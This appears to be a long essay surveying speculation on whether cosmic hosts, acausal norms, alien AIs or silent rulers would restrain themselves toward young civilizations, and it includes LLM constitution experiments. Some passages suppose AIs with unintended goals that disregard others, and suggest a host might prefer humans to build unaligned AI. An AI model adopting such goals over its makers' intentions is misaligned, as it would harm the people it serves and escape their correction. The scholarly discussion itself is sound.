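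Treutlein notes that the difference between extortion and a fair trade depends on what we take as the default. If the default is that AIs leave inhabited planets alone, an AI that destroys one is the aggressor, and a defender of the bargain could call punishing it law enforcement rather than extortion. But if each AI may do as it likes with whatever it can reach, the punisher is the one making demands. Calling the punishment law enforcement therefore assumes the rule that the bargain was meant to establish.

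### Minds too strange to predict

9-tsiak describes the Older Brother in its simulation as a generic model of a negotiating partner. If 9-tsiak would have imagined the same partner whatever the real older brothers were like, they gain nothing by being trustworthy.

With the stakes in Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver's predictions only have to be right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time for being a person who pays to be the better policy. But the driver has to beat chance about this particular traveller. An AI can't easily do that for a mind that evolved in another star system, or one that another civilization created by mistake.

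Critch's later essay, *Acausal normalcy* (2023), is probably the best reply. Critch argues that stories about acausal trade rely too much on simulation. Two civilizations that simulate each other simulating each other would need endless computing power, but a short argument about what both would accept can replace the simulation. Critch also expects general norms to matter more than deals between pairs, because a civilization that follows a widely shared norm satisfies many strangers at once without guessing what each one wants.

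Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, which means not crossing one without the consent of whoever is on the other side. His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. He thinks such norms are good candidates for independent discovery because the boundaries really exist, so anyone who reflects on them can expect others to notice them too. One of his cosmic-scale examples is the norm that aliens should obtain our consent "in some fashion" before visiting Earth.

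Unlike Alexander's bargain, this norm would protect people for their own sake, so it would still apply after humans had built an AI. The restraint would end if they consented to contact, whether or not they had built one, and a civilization could also ask for contact itself. But as with isolated peoples, asking for consent seems to require making contact first.

In a comment on *Acausal normalcy*, Wei Dai asks why civilizations would settle on norms like these instead of merging all their goals into one. He adds that many of the participants may be AIs with goals their makers never intended. Critch answers that merging needs boundaries too, because the parties have to decide how to combine their goals, for example by adding or multiplying them, and how to deal with a party that has exaggerated its preferences to get a bigger share. That is a good reason for AIs to respect boundaries between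 themselves, but it doesn't show that a planet without an AI would count as one of the parties.

Many human boundaries also hold partly because the people they protect can fight back or call the police, and a precursor civilization can do neither against a superintelligence. Critch notes that humans break norms about respecting boundaries all the time, and he strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them. The same doubt applies to Nick Bostrom's larger idea of norms set by a cosmic host. If Critch is right, Earth's safety would depend on whether distant civilizations had managed to build AIs that care about boundaries.

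## Norms set by a cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that the most powerful beings anywhere may already have norms that apply to us. He uses the term "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, including any universes besides our own. Its members might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or beings who run our world as a simulation. He thinks humans would have reason to respect the host's norms and to build a superintelligence that respects them too.

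Bostrom gives reasons why a host that could interfere on Earth might choose not to, and he says those reasons could later lapse, but he doesn't claim that the host has a rule of non-interference. Humans building a superintelligence is one of the events that could bring Earth within the host's reach, so his argument includes a possible condition for ending the restraint.

### Why there might be a host

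Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several separate ways one could exist. Advanced civilizations might run vast numbers of simulated histories, and if they do, most people with lives like ours may be living in one. The universe may be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. Some theories of physics predict other universes, and some religions describe a god powerful enough to be a host. *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), a response to the paper, calls the host God. Even if no host exists yet, humans might create one by building a superintelligence.

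Of these possible hosts, only simulators, gods and relatively close neighbours could be restraining themselves. A civilization too far away for anything it sends to ever reach us couldn't interfere even if it wanted to. The size of the universe is perhaps the best evidence for a host, but it is mostly evidence for one that can't reach us. The case for simulators, for gods and for close neighbours is in each instance more doubtful. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains anyone else.

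The case for simulators also depends on how we interpret quantum physics. Adapting Bostrom's example, suppose that a quantum coin toss decides whether a civilization ever runs simulations, and that one that does runs 999 copies of its own history. If the coin lands only one way, the chance that we live in a simulation is about 50 per cent, as long as we don't give extra weight to universes with more observers. Under the many-worlds interpretation, the coin lands both ways, in two branches of equal weight. The simulated histories then outweigh the real ones by about 500 to 1, so the chance rises to 99.8 per cent. Bostrom adds that this may make no practical difference to someone who cares about everyone impartially, because the expected number of simulated people, weighted by branch, is no greater under many-worlds.

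### Why a host might hold back

A simulator could presumably reach every part of our world, so it is the clearest case of a host that might be restraining itself. Bostrom suggests that a simulation's purpose might require the simulator not to interfere. He also mentions the religious idea that God could intervene anywhere but sometimes refrains so that people can exercise free will.

His secular example is a couple who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee this. They might decide not to, because it would be overbearing or disrespect the child's autonomy, but still hope the child will choose the farm.

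Unlike Ball's zookeepers, who want nothing in particular from the animals, these parents want the child to make a specific choice and to make it freely. This kind of restraint protects how people make decisions, but it doesn't require leaving them alone. Parents who refuse to use the serum would still pull the child out of a river. Similarly, a host that respected our autonomy would have had no obvious reason to tolerate smallpox. The example is therefore a better explanation of why nobody manipulates us than of why nobody helps us. A simulation that works only if the simulator stays out of it would explain both.

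### How cosmic norms could form

Bostrom allows that the members of the host might be in conflict or might not interact at all, but he describes several ways they could come to share norms.

Members of a cosmic host might agree on norms because they end up wanting the same things. Sufficiently enlightened beings may agree about what matters, or societies that can take advice from AIs and redesign themselves may drift towards similar values. Bostrom doesn't think humanity's failure to agree so far is strong evidence against this, because technology will change the conditions so much. He also suggests that many civilizations may build AIs with goals their makers never intended, and that, for all anyone knows, nearly all of these AIs go wrong in the same direction. They would then have little reason to fight one another, but their shared goals wouldn't give them a reason to spare anyone else.

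*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) describes writers who think that human ideas about justice and moral concern can extend to extraterrestrials and even to AI. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that aliens would include us in their morality.

Norms could also form through contact, much as they do between people and countries. Even enemies can want the same rule, as in Bostrom's example of two countries at war that both wish someone strong enough would make them stop. Members of the host that never meet might still coordinate by modelling one another's choices, which is a form of acausal cooperation.

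Critch's *Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal* (2026) describes another way to reach shared norms without contact. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people who can't communicate coordinate by choosing the answer they expect others to choose. Critch asks how beings across the cosmos would answer a question such as "Is stealing good or bad?" if they were all trying to give the same answer. Critch expects them to say "bad", because stealing means taking something from inside another's boundary.

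Readers of Critch's essay raised two good objections. One was that a civilization might treat stealing from its own members and stealing from outsiders as separate questions, and approve of the second. Critch replied that groups belong to larger systems, which also do better through trade than through fighting. This reply doesn't help precursor civilizations much, because it assumes that the outsiders can trade or fight. The other objection was that a civilization made up of countless agents serving one central superintelligence, which took over its planet by conquest or threats, might never think of stealing as a moral issue.

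Critch also accepts that people can recognise a norm without following it. In some communities where Critch grew up, everyone would have known they were expected to call premarital sex "bad", but most people had it anyway. An AI could know that practically everyone in the cosmos condemns invading inhabited planets and still invade one.

None of this establishes what the norms are. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, the draft that introduced the cosmic host, Bostrom (2022) guesses that we should avoid harming things the host probably cares about, cooperate where everyone can gain, be modest, and secure resources that cosmic norms can later govern. Leaving younger civilizations alone isn't on his list. It might follow from the first guess if the host cares about such civilizations, but the last guess would give the host's members a reason to claim the empty star systems around those civilizations.

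### Reasons to respect the norms

Bostrom gives a prudential reason for respecting cosmic norms, which is that what happens to us may depend on whether we do. He also gives several moral reasons. The norms might be part of what morality is. We might owe the host the kind of deference a guest owes to house rules or a new immigrant owes to the law. The host may also be a better judge of right and wrong, since it knows far more than we do and there is no reason to think our species is unusually good at finding moral truths.

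Another of Bostrom's examples is a sleeping compartment on a train, where every passenger but one wants the window open. Even if that passenger is strong enough to close it anyway, they may have a moral reason not to. Bostrom uses this to argue that humans should defer to the host. But the host is the one strong enough to impose its preference, so the example supports at least as well the conclusion that the host should respect our wishes.

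If the orthogonality thesis is true, the host's behaviour might be a poor guide to what is right, however much the host knows. Trusting someone's moral judgement is also different from letting them have what they want. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) lists questions about whether a less advanced civilization should give way to a more advanced one, including whether that principle would still be right if humans were the advanced ones, taking from someone weaker. Anyone who would say no has a reason not to accept the principle when humans are the weaker party.

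### Superintelligence as a release condition

Bostrom argues that cosmic norms may have very little influence on Earth now, because humans mostly don't know what the norms require, feel little need to follow them, and have almost no power beyond the planet's surface. A superintelligence would be better at working out what the host wants and recognizing any reasons to comply, and it would have the power to act on those reasons throughout our region of space. The host's preferences could then start to govern this region even if the host never sent a ship or a message.

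Other versions of this release condition need some way of noticing a new AI from far away, as Good's Chief Entities would. The cosmic host wouldn't need to notice anything, because the new AI would work out the host's norms and apply them itself. This is also one of the few proposals that could work over distances too great for light to cross. But it works only if the new AI cares about the host's wishes and guesses them correctly.

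Bostrom lists two other ways people could come within the host's reach. A more advanced civilization might make physical contact with them, or the host's reasons for restraint might stop applying. In his religious example of the second, God might shape people's souls more directly after they die, once they have had enough chance to exercise free will.

The end of restraint could be much worse for us if we live in a simulation. Bostrom notes that a simulation might run until a fixed date or until someone inside it builds a superintelligence. He mentions this because delaying superintelligence would affect how much computing the simulation needs. But if the simulation stops when superintelligence arrives, the event that ends the restraint also ends our world, unless the simulator keeps it running.

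Bostrom hopes that, if the world continues, the new superintelligence will be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms and helps its other members. The norms might let it keep some resources for its own purposes. Its influence would depend on the host's rules, which might give one vote to each civilization, one vote to each joule of energy, or more votes to older and stronger civilizations. Humans would count for practically nothing under some of these rules, but Bostrom thinks we shouldn't insist on the rule that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order has a different one.

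### Would the host mind a delay?

A host that cares about what happens here may want us to build a superintelligence if it expects our region to be better with one. Bostrom thinks almost any host would welcome an AI that shared its aims, because that AI would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. An AI with other aims might still be a useful trading partner, though a quarrelsome one might be unwelcome. Bostrom doesn't discuss what the host would do about an unwelcome AI.

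Bostrom considers three effects of delaying superintelligence. The lost time probably matters little on an astronomical scale, although a host that cared about living people might mind that about 60 million of them die each year. A delay could also change the superintelligence's character, but he can't tell whether for better or worse. He finds only the third effect both important and moderately clear. Most delays would make it more likely that nobody ever builds a superintelligence, because humanity might first go extinct or get permanently stuck under a regime that uses AI to suppress dissent.

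He illustrates this with two six-month pauses. In one, a company that is a year ahead of its competitors stops to double-check its safety measures, and can't wait much longer because the others are catching up. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban all use of advanced AI models. The host would have more reason to worry about the ban, because public opinion may harden while it lasts and the agencies enforcing it may gain the power to extend it.

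Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* reports the impression that Bostrom was warming to the idea of building superintelligence fast. Bostrom's paper is more cautious. He says the host may prefer us to solve the alignment problem (giving an AI the goals its makers intend), as long as this doesn't much increase the risk of never building superintelligence. He also says he hasn't tried to cover everything relevant to an overall judgement.

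Bostrom thinks human values could suit the host because they are fairly easy to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, so an AI with human values would probably be willing to share. But the host's interests might not match ours. If AIs with unintended goals usually end up with the same goal, and such AIs make up most of the host, the host might prefer that we fail to align our AIs. Respecting its wishes could then mean building an AI that doesn't care about us.

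### A ladder of assumptions

Chakrabarti's *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) is the sequel to an essay on the forum LessWrong that examines what Bostrom takes for granted. The essay arranges his assumptions as a ladder, in which each one depends on those before it:

1. Rationality is a useful guide to how superintelligences and extraterrestrials behave.
2. At least some of them can coordinate on a large scale.
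3. They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
4. Some of these preferences bind us morally, or give us prudential reasons to comply.
5. A superintelligence could discover what the preferences are.

The essay questions whether all intelligent beings reason in ways we would recognise. It cites Lineweaver's argument that evolution doesn't tend to produce human-like intelligence. Octopuses, for example, have dexterous arms but no technology comparable to ours. A species might be well adapted to its world and have no concept of a moral rule. This is a serious objection to predictions about alien life in general, but it is weaker for civilizations that build superintelligence, because they must first do a good deal of planning and cooperating.

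Coordination would also be difficult, because of the long delays and because the parties to a treaty might only be able to check on one another where their territories meet. The essay concludes that these conditions favour either small governments covering a few star systems or very simple rules covering many. "Leave inhabited planets alone" is a simple rule, but a civilization watching from the border couldn't easily tell whether its neighbour was obeying it in the interior.

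Even civilizations that could coordinate might not care about events far from home. The essay points out that Bostrom never says how many advanced civilizations belong to the host. If most don't belong, the host's preferences are those of a powerful minority, and we have less moral reason to defer to them.

The essay also distinguishes a norm from domination. Several parties follow a norm because each expects the others to follow it. Under domination, a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with negligible effort. The unbreakable codex that Newman and Sagan imagined would be domination, and so would most rules that a simulator made for the people in its simulation. We might be wise to obey such rules, but we would have much less moral reason to obey them than to follow a norm.

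If many civilizations leave Earth alone because each expects the rest to do the same, we might stay safe even if one of them changed its mind, because the others would object. If a single dominant power leaves us alone, we depend entirely on its wishes, and Bostrom's reasons for expecting shared norms don't make us any safer.

Even a superintelligence may be unable to discover the norms. It might not be able to determine by reasoning alone whether a host exists, so it might have to search for signals from other civilizations or for signs that it is in a simulation. If it found one distant civilization, it still wouldn't know what all the others wanted.

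The essay still tries to list norms that very different civilizations might share: keeping their beliefs accurate, giving some weight to every being whose welfare matters, making the prevention of extreme suffering a priority, cooperating with similar agents elsewhere, and preferring actions they can reverse. The preference for reversible actions supports leaving young civilizations alone, because nobody can undo contact. But the priority on preventing extreme suffering supports stepping in, and there has been so much of it on Earth that a host following all of these norms might interfere here.

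### Asking language models

In *Time to think about ASI constitutions* (2025), Chakrabarti complained that the constitution of the AI company Anthropic, a document of principles for its Claude models, mainly considers human welfare and ignores anything like the values of a cosmic host. Chakrabarti's later experiments test what happens when a constitution includes such values.

One experiment began with 37 clauses based on an early version of Anthropic's constitution. Language models playing six moral thinkers proposed changes to each clause. Five of the thinkers represented human traditions, such as Kantian ethics and Kyoto School Buddhism, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. Another model combined the changes into two new constitutions, one assuming a 10 per cent chance that the host exists and the other assuming 90 per cent.

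Chakrabarti then gave models from several companies 30 invented scenarios, drawn from science fiction, fantasy and Indigenous stories. The models had to choose between helping humans, reducing suffering and doing what the host would want. Some had one of the constitutions in their prompt and others had none. Most of the results come from only three runs.

Without a constitution, the models' preferences differed by company. Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 favoured reducing suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's option most often among these companies' models, but still only 18 per cent of the time. Apart from Gemini, the models almost always ranked that option last.

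Gemini 3 Pro chose the host 35 per cent of the time with the 90 per cent constitution and about 3 per cent of the time with the 10 per cent version. Claude models reacted less, and not all in the same way. The table shows how the 90 per cent constitution changed their choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Host's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
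| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

With 30 scenarios, a 3-point change is about one scenario, so Opus 4.6 hardly changed. Gemini's 17-point rise is about five scenarios.

Gemini moved even further, by 25 points, with a constitution that didn't mention aliens, simulations or human welfare and only contained instructions to reason about which policies agents in general should adopt. Chakrabarti takes this as a sign that Gemini was following the decision theory and not just reacting to cosmic language. But this constitution also lacked the 90 per cent version's rule that preventing severe suffering comes first, and Chakrabarti accepts that this could explain the difference. In one scenario, doing what the host wanted meant letting trillions of simulated beings suffer. Several models that sided with the host when they had no constitution stopped doing so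 with the 90 per cent one. Chakrabarti suggests testing a constitution of the same length and structure with scrambled content. If that moved Gemini just as much, the decision theory would probably not be the cause.

The models also answered questions about puzzles in which someone predicts their choices. The 90 per cent constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro's answers 29 points towards evidential decision theory and Opus 4.5's 12 points. Opus could therefore adopt some of the reasoning behind the cosmic host without often siding with it. OLMo 3.1, a model anyone can download, had seemed easy to persuade in the scenarios. But on the puzzles, one version moved away from evidential decision theory and another often gave no clear answer, so Chakrabarti doubts that OLMo understood the idea.

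Chakrabarti also had models discuss the host at length. One copy of Claude Opus 4.1, instructed to be slightly more sympathetic to the idea than its partner, gave up defending it after little more than 20 turns. A Gemini model objected that Bostrom's proposal gambles humanity's future on the assumption that "the universe is a polite society". Several models recommended restraint, such as not broadcasting to the stars and not expanding aggressively, but mostly to keep humanity safe. Their advice isn't evidence that an AI would hold back for the sake of a weaker civilization.

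One result gives a reason not to read too much into what the models wrote. In two panel discussions, Gemini 3 Pro had the 10 per cent constitution but claimed it contained language about a much more probable host. Other models corrected it by quoting the text, and in one discussion Gemini accused them of hallucinating. The error didn't appear in later attempts, and Chakrabarti couldn't rule out a fault in the code.

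### What the answers reveal about a superintelligence

Choosing an option in a story is different from acting on it. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, lists further experiments. Some use strategy games to test whether a constitution changes how models behave towards other players. Others try to alter the internal activity of a Qwen model to change which decision theory it uses. If this also made the model more willing to side with the host, it would be much better evidence that the decision theory caused its choices.

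Even a clear result would be hard to apply to an AI from another planet. Today's models learn from human writing, and their developers train them to be helpful and to avoid harm. Other language models wrote the scenarios and constitutions in these experiments, so the models were partly responding to ideas they already shared. An AI built by another species would have none of this background.

For the same reason, agreement between today's models would be poor evidence that all advanced minds come to share values. Their disagreements are slightly more informative. These models learned from much of the same human culture and still had different priorities, and Gemini's answers moved towards human welfare and reducing suffering between versions 3 and 3.1. This suggests that a model's values depend heavily on how its developers train it, which is weak evidence against expecting AIs from different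 planets to agree. Bostrom could reply that he means far more advanced minds, ones that can examine and redesign themselves, and experiments on current models can't test that.

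## Silent rulers who step in when a rival appears

Bostrom hopes that a new superintelligence could join the cosmic host as a good citizen. Other writers expect an established power to see it as a rival. In their scenarios, this power controls our part of space, leaves young civilizations alone for a very long time, and stops them shortly before they become a threat. The condition that ends its restraint resembles those in earlier proposals, but it leads to suppression instead of a welcome.

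In *Silent cosmic rulers* (2024), the philosopher Magnus Vinding describes what he calls quiet expansionist aliens. They spread as far as they can but make no changes visible from a distance. They let life arise in the space they control, but don't let any civilization grow to match their technology and power. Vinding argues that people dismiss this idea too quickly, though he doesn't claim that such rulers exist.

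### The grabby aliens model

Vinding offers his picture as an alternative to the grabby aliens model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). That model starts from the question of why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe.

The paper assumes that life must pass several hard steps to produce a civilization, each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of passing *n* such steps within a time *T* is then proportional to *Tⁿ*. On the rare planets where life passes them all, the steps are on average about equally spaced, so the intervals in Earth's history roughly indicate their number. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12 or 13 steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left on Earth, which suggests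 four. The paper uses six as a cautious middle value.

If a civilization takes six steps to evolve, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce one. Most stars outlast the Sun, and some last about two thousand times as long. If planets around these longer-lived stars are habitable, nearly all civilizations should arise in the distant future.

Hanson and colleagues argue that we appeared early because civilizations like ours can arise only before grabby civilizations fill the universe. Grabby civilizations expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they take, prevent civilizations like ours from arising there, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them.

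The model's only other inputs are how often grabby civilizations arise and how fast they spread. The paper estimates the first by treating today as a typical date for one to arise, and the second from the fact that we can't see any. Slow expanders would cover large parts of our sky, but the fastest arrive soon after their light does, so few people would see them before they arrived. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light, already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and will probably meet our descendants in 200 million to 2 billion years.

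The grabby aliens paper states that its assumptions rule out the zoo hypothesis. It leaves out any civilizations that might arise inside grabby territory, because they would be able to see that they were there. Its results are therefore no evidence against Vinding's rulers, whom people could live among without noticing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly argues that if machines spread quietly, the lack of a visible frontier is only weak evidence that nobody is expanding.

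### Why rulers might leave no trace

Vinding suggests several motives for quiet expansion. A civilization spread thinly over many stars might stay united more easily, because no part would grow large enough to develop its own goals and fight the rest. It might also be hiding from rivals, even if it isn't sure they are hostile. Advanced civilizations might have found that staying quiet keeps the peace between them. Vinding compares this to international waters, which states rarely try to seize because they expect a larger coalition to reverse the seizure. A quiet civilization might also want to learn from young ones.

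Only the last of these is a reason to let young civilizations exist. A power that sterilized every planet it reached could also be thinly spread, well hidden and peaceful towards its equals. Hiding may be a reason to get rid of us, because our broadcasts could draw a rival's attention to the neighbourhood. So the restraint in Vinding's model depends on how much the rulers want to learn.

Kuiper and Morris thought older civilizations would want our original ideas. Vinding's rulers watch young civilizations for a more strategic reason. They expect to meet other civilizations as advanced as their own one day, and seeing how young ones develop helps them estimate how common such equals are and whether those equals are likely to cooperate or fight. This information would interest even an AI that didn't care about art or philosophy.

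### Probes sent from Earth

In *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*, Vinding tries to make the idea seem less strange by imagining humans' successors doing the same thing. AI progress continues, and whoever rules Earth sends AI-driven probes to other stars to study life there. The probes stay out of sight, pay special attention to civilizations whose technology is approaching their own, and eventually stop those civilizations from catching up. Vinding guesses that something like this has a 1 to 10 per cent chance.

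He then asks why the same story should seem absurd if Earth is one of the planets being watched. Suppose one civilization sends out probes that find a thousand others at about our stage of development. If all we know is that we are one of these 1,001 civilizations, the chance that we are the explorers is 1 in 1,001. Even if the probes find only two others, we are twice as likely to be among the watched as to be the watchers. Vinding concludes that we should think it more likely that someone is watching us than that our descendants will watch others.

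The argument limits Vinding's own guess. If explorers typically find a thousand civilizations, our chance of being watched is a thousand times our chance of becoming explorers, so our chance of becoming explorers can't be more than about 0.1 per cent. A 10 per cent chance would allow for at most nine watched civilizations per explorer, and a 1 per cent chance for at most 99. Someone who finds the Earth version plausible and the other version absurd has to change their mind about one of them, but they could do so by deciding that Earth's probes will probably never find anyone to watch.

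### Watching until the danger outweighs the knowledge

Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, reaches a similar conclusion from instrumental convergence, which would give any visiting civilization reasons to survive and to acquire resources. Shipping materials between stars is less efficient than making them at home, so information is the resource most worth collecting abroad. The visitor would therefore have two objectives, to remove threats to its existence and to learn.

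The first objective on its own leads to the dark forest, an idea from Liu Cixin's science fiction in which every civilization is a hidden hunter that shoots any other it finds. Civilizations can't build trust across interstellar distances, a harmless neighbour might suddenly leap ahead in technology, and whoever strikes first probably wins. Lane thinks AI makes the danger of a sudden leap much worse. A civilization 100 light years away that picked up today's signals would learn that humans have a violent history, have put weapons in space and are developing AI. The signals would take 100 years to arrive, and we might already be dangerous by then.

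Lane also points out a problem with the dark forest as an explanation of our situation. A civilization that cared only about survival could send probes to destroy life on other planets long before it developed any technology. Many planets are billions of years older than Earth, and life here has never hidden, yet we are still alive. He infers that no ancient civilization in our Galaxy has taken the strategy this far.

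Lane's solution combines the two objectives. An inhabited planet keeps producing new information, so a visitor that is sure it can end the civilization quickly has a reason to wait. It watches until the danger outweighs the value of the information, then acts. He calls this termination, which could mean extinction or any lesser measure that removes the threat.

Secrecy serves both objectives. People who knew about the visitor might copy its technology, demand something in return for what it learns, or prepare to resist. They might also broadcast the location of its home planet, and Lane points out in *Self-Preservation and Information* that this could lead a stronger enemy to attack it. This explanation requires only one civilization to behave this way, unlike a treaty among many. Our survival so far fits the hypothesis, as Lane notes, because humans are not yet a danger to anyone else, but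 it would fit equally well if the galaxy had no other civilizations.

### Hidden aliens who forbid expansion

Robin Hanson, the economist who led the work on grabby aliens, has also described aliens who are nearly the opposite. He proposed them as the most believable way for UFOs to be alien craft, but stressed that he was claiming only that the story "isn't crazy", not that it was true.

In *UFOs*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson supposes that life begins only about once per million galaxies, and that ours began on a planet he calls Eden. In his scenario, a rock knocked off Eden carried microbes to the crowded cluster of young stars where the Sun formed, and life spread to many of the Sun's siblings before they drifted apart. One of those siblings produced a civilization millions of years before Earth did. This would explain why we have a neighbour in an otherwise lifeless universe,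 and it would mean that only one civilization has to keep the rule.

The rule is a ban on colonizing other stars or visibly remaking them. A fuller version on Overcoming Bias suggests that a world government imposed the ban before it had any colonies, because they would be hard to control and might escape its laws. It might also have banned advanced AI. According to Overcoming Bias' *Explaining all the weird UFO aliens*, such a government would take an interest in us because some humans want to settle the Galaxy, and their descendants could probably do it in much less than a million years.

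Destroying us would be the surest way to prevent that, and since the aliens haven't done it, Hanson infers that they would prefer us to obey willingly. He thinks they let us glimpse impressive, peaceful craft so that we will admire and imitate them, and that they stay silent because we would probably hate some of their answers to our questions. If enough of us defied the ban, they would probably turn to a "stick plan in reserve", which in the fuller version means weapons in orbit around Earth.

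This is a very indirect way to teach a rule, and a government that wanted voluntary obedience could simply state it. Hanson expects people to work out the ban once they believe in the aliens, but most people who hear about UFOs don't conclude that aliens are responsible, let alone that humans should stay in the Solar System.

### The link to UFO reports

All three writers connect their ideas with UFOs, or unidentified anomalous phenomena. Lane accepts that investigators have found ordinary explanations for perhaps 95 per cent of reports, but argues that this reveals little about the rest because the reports don't all have the same cause. Hanson's *Pre-Sputnik Earth-Orbit Glints* (2025) describes flashes of sunlight, apparently from large flat objects high above Earth, before humans had launched anything into orbit. He calls them the strongest evidence so far that some UFOs are aliens.

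Crawford gives three reasons to doubt that unexplained sightings are extraterrestrial visitors. Nothing logically connects such a sighting with extraterrestrials, no persuasive evidence shows that any sighting was their work, and visitors here today would imply a crowded galaxy, which no other evidence supports. Hanson's story avoids the third problem, because life from Eden gives Earth one close neighbour without filling the Galaxy. The other two also apply to the flashes. Even if something in orbit caused them, that wouldn't show who put it there.

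*Point by point reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs* reports the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that if aliens wanted to leave us alone, we would appear to be alone. Lane answers that spies sometimes make mistakes and may reveal themselves on purpose to test our defences. That is possible, but it makes the idea harder to test, because both sightings and a lack of sightings would fit it. The case for silent rulers doesn't depend on UFOs, and competent rulers would probably leave no reports to investigate.

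### Counting observers

Vinding's main positive argument is that quiet rulers allow more people like us to exist. Whether this makes such rulers more likely depends on which of two well-known rules we use to reason from our own existence.

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) describes the Self-Indication Assumption as reasoning as if you were randomly selected from all possible observers. A hypothesis with twice as many observers gives you twice as many ways to exist, so it becomes correspondingly more probable. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist. This favours hypotheses that make our situation typical, however many observers there are.

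Suppose you give Vinding's quiet model a 1 per cent chance and a grabby model 99 per cent, and the quiet model has 100 times as many observers like us. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you multiply each probability by the number of these observers, which changes the odds from 1:99 to 100:99 and raises the quiet model to about 50 per cent. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the quiet model stays at 1 per cent if the observers you count all see an empty sky in both models, because our situation is then equally typical in both.

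The second rule can still support Vinding's view if the universe has both kinds of expander. If 99 out of every 100 civilizations like ours live under quiet rulers, then we probably do too. But we would first need some other reason to believe we live in such a universe.

The factor of 100 is only an illustration and may be far too high. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) argues that the Self-Indication Assumption should count only observers with the same information as ours, meaning those living about 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang in an apparently empty region. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations have left 50 to 60 per cent of the universe free. If quiet rulers left all of the universe free and life was equally common in both models, the quiet model would have at most twice as many observers like us. That would raise the quiet model's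 probability from 1 per cent to only 2 per cent.

A factor of 100 is possible if life is much more common under quiet rulers. Grabby civilizations can't be very common, because they would have filled the universe before we appeared. That limit doesn't apply to quiet rulers, so the factor could be enormous, but then the argument depends on a guess about how common life is.

### Why many people reject the inference

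In Bostrom's well-known objection to the Self-Indication Assumption, physicists are choosing between two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment that will settle the matter, but a philosopher tells them not to bother because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely. Most people think the philosopher is being presumptuous, but the conclusion follows from the assumption.

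In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković examines several arguments for the assumption and finds them flawed or inconclusive. He adds that nobody has settled what counts as an observer, which is a problem for all reasoning of this kind. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), the physicist S. Jay Olson defends a version that avoids this problem by asking only how likely a theory makes it that someone has exactly our evidence. He also likes that its predictions depend less on initial guesses about how common expanding civilizations are, but neither advantage makes the philosopher's advice easier to accept.

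Even people who accept the assumption can't apply it to Vinding's model alone, because it favours every hypothesis with many observers. If the example included a third hypothesis that started at 0.1 per cent but had 10,000 times as many observers as the grabby model, that hypothesis would end up at about 83 per cent and the quiet model at 8 per cent. Simulations could easily contain that many observers, if advanced civilizations run enough of them.

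The choice of anthropic assumption also affects an objection to Vinding. Quiet rulers let new civilizations keep arising, so there is no deadline to explain why humans are early. Vinding replies that we may not be early, since planets around long-lived stars may be unsuitable for life. Lane goes further and says there is little evidence for hard steps. But our early date is puzzling only if we expect to be typical, as we would under the Self-Sampling Assumption. Someone who uses the Self-Indication Assumption to support quiet rulers can therefore ignore the puzzle. People who use the Self-Sampling Assumption do face it, but they may have no reason to raise the probability of quiet rulers in the first place.

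### Would quiet rulers lose the race?

Readers of Vinding's essay suggested that quiet expanders would spread more slowly than grabby ones. Capturing most of a star's energy visibly changes the star, so a civilization that wants to stay hidden has less energy for launching ships. Grabby civilizations would then reach most places first. Vinding answered that building huge collectors might slow expansion, and that both kinds of civilization may be able to reach the highest practical speed.

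Olson gives two reasons to think the difference would be small. Ships become much harder to launch as their speed increases, so ambitious civilizations should all end up with similar speeds. Journeys between galaxies also take so long that the time spent building new ships at each stop hardly matters.

A head start could make up for a small difference in speed. Suppose a quiet civilization spreads at 45 per cent of light speed, and a grabby one sets out from the same region 100 million years later at 50 per cent. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the quiet civilization arrives first everywhere within 450 million light years. Within that distance, it could impose its rule much as Bracewell's pre-emptive civilization would.

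A ruler that arrives first may still lose its territory, because if it uses only one star in a thousand, it will have far less energy than a neighbour that uses them all. Vinding suggests that quiet rulers might respond to other expanders, especially hostile ones, by ending their restraint and allowing no new life in their territory. This is another possible trigger, and it doesn't depend on how a young civilization behaves, so Earth could lose its protection because of a border dispute millions of light years away.

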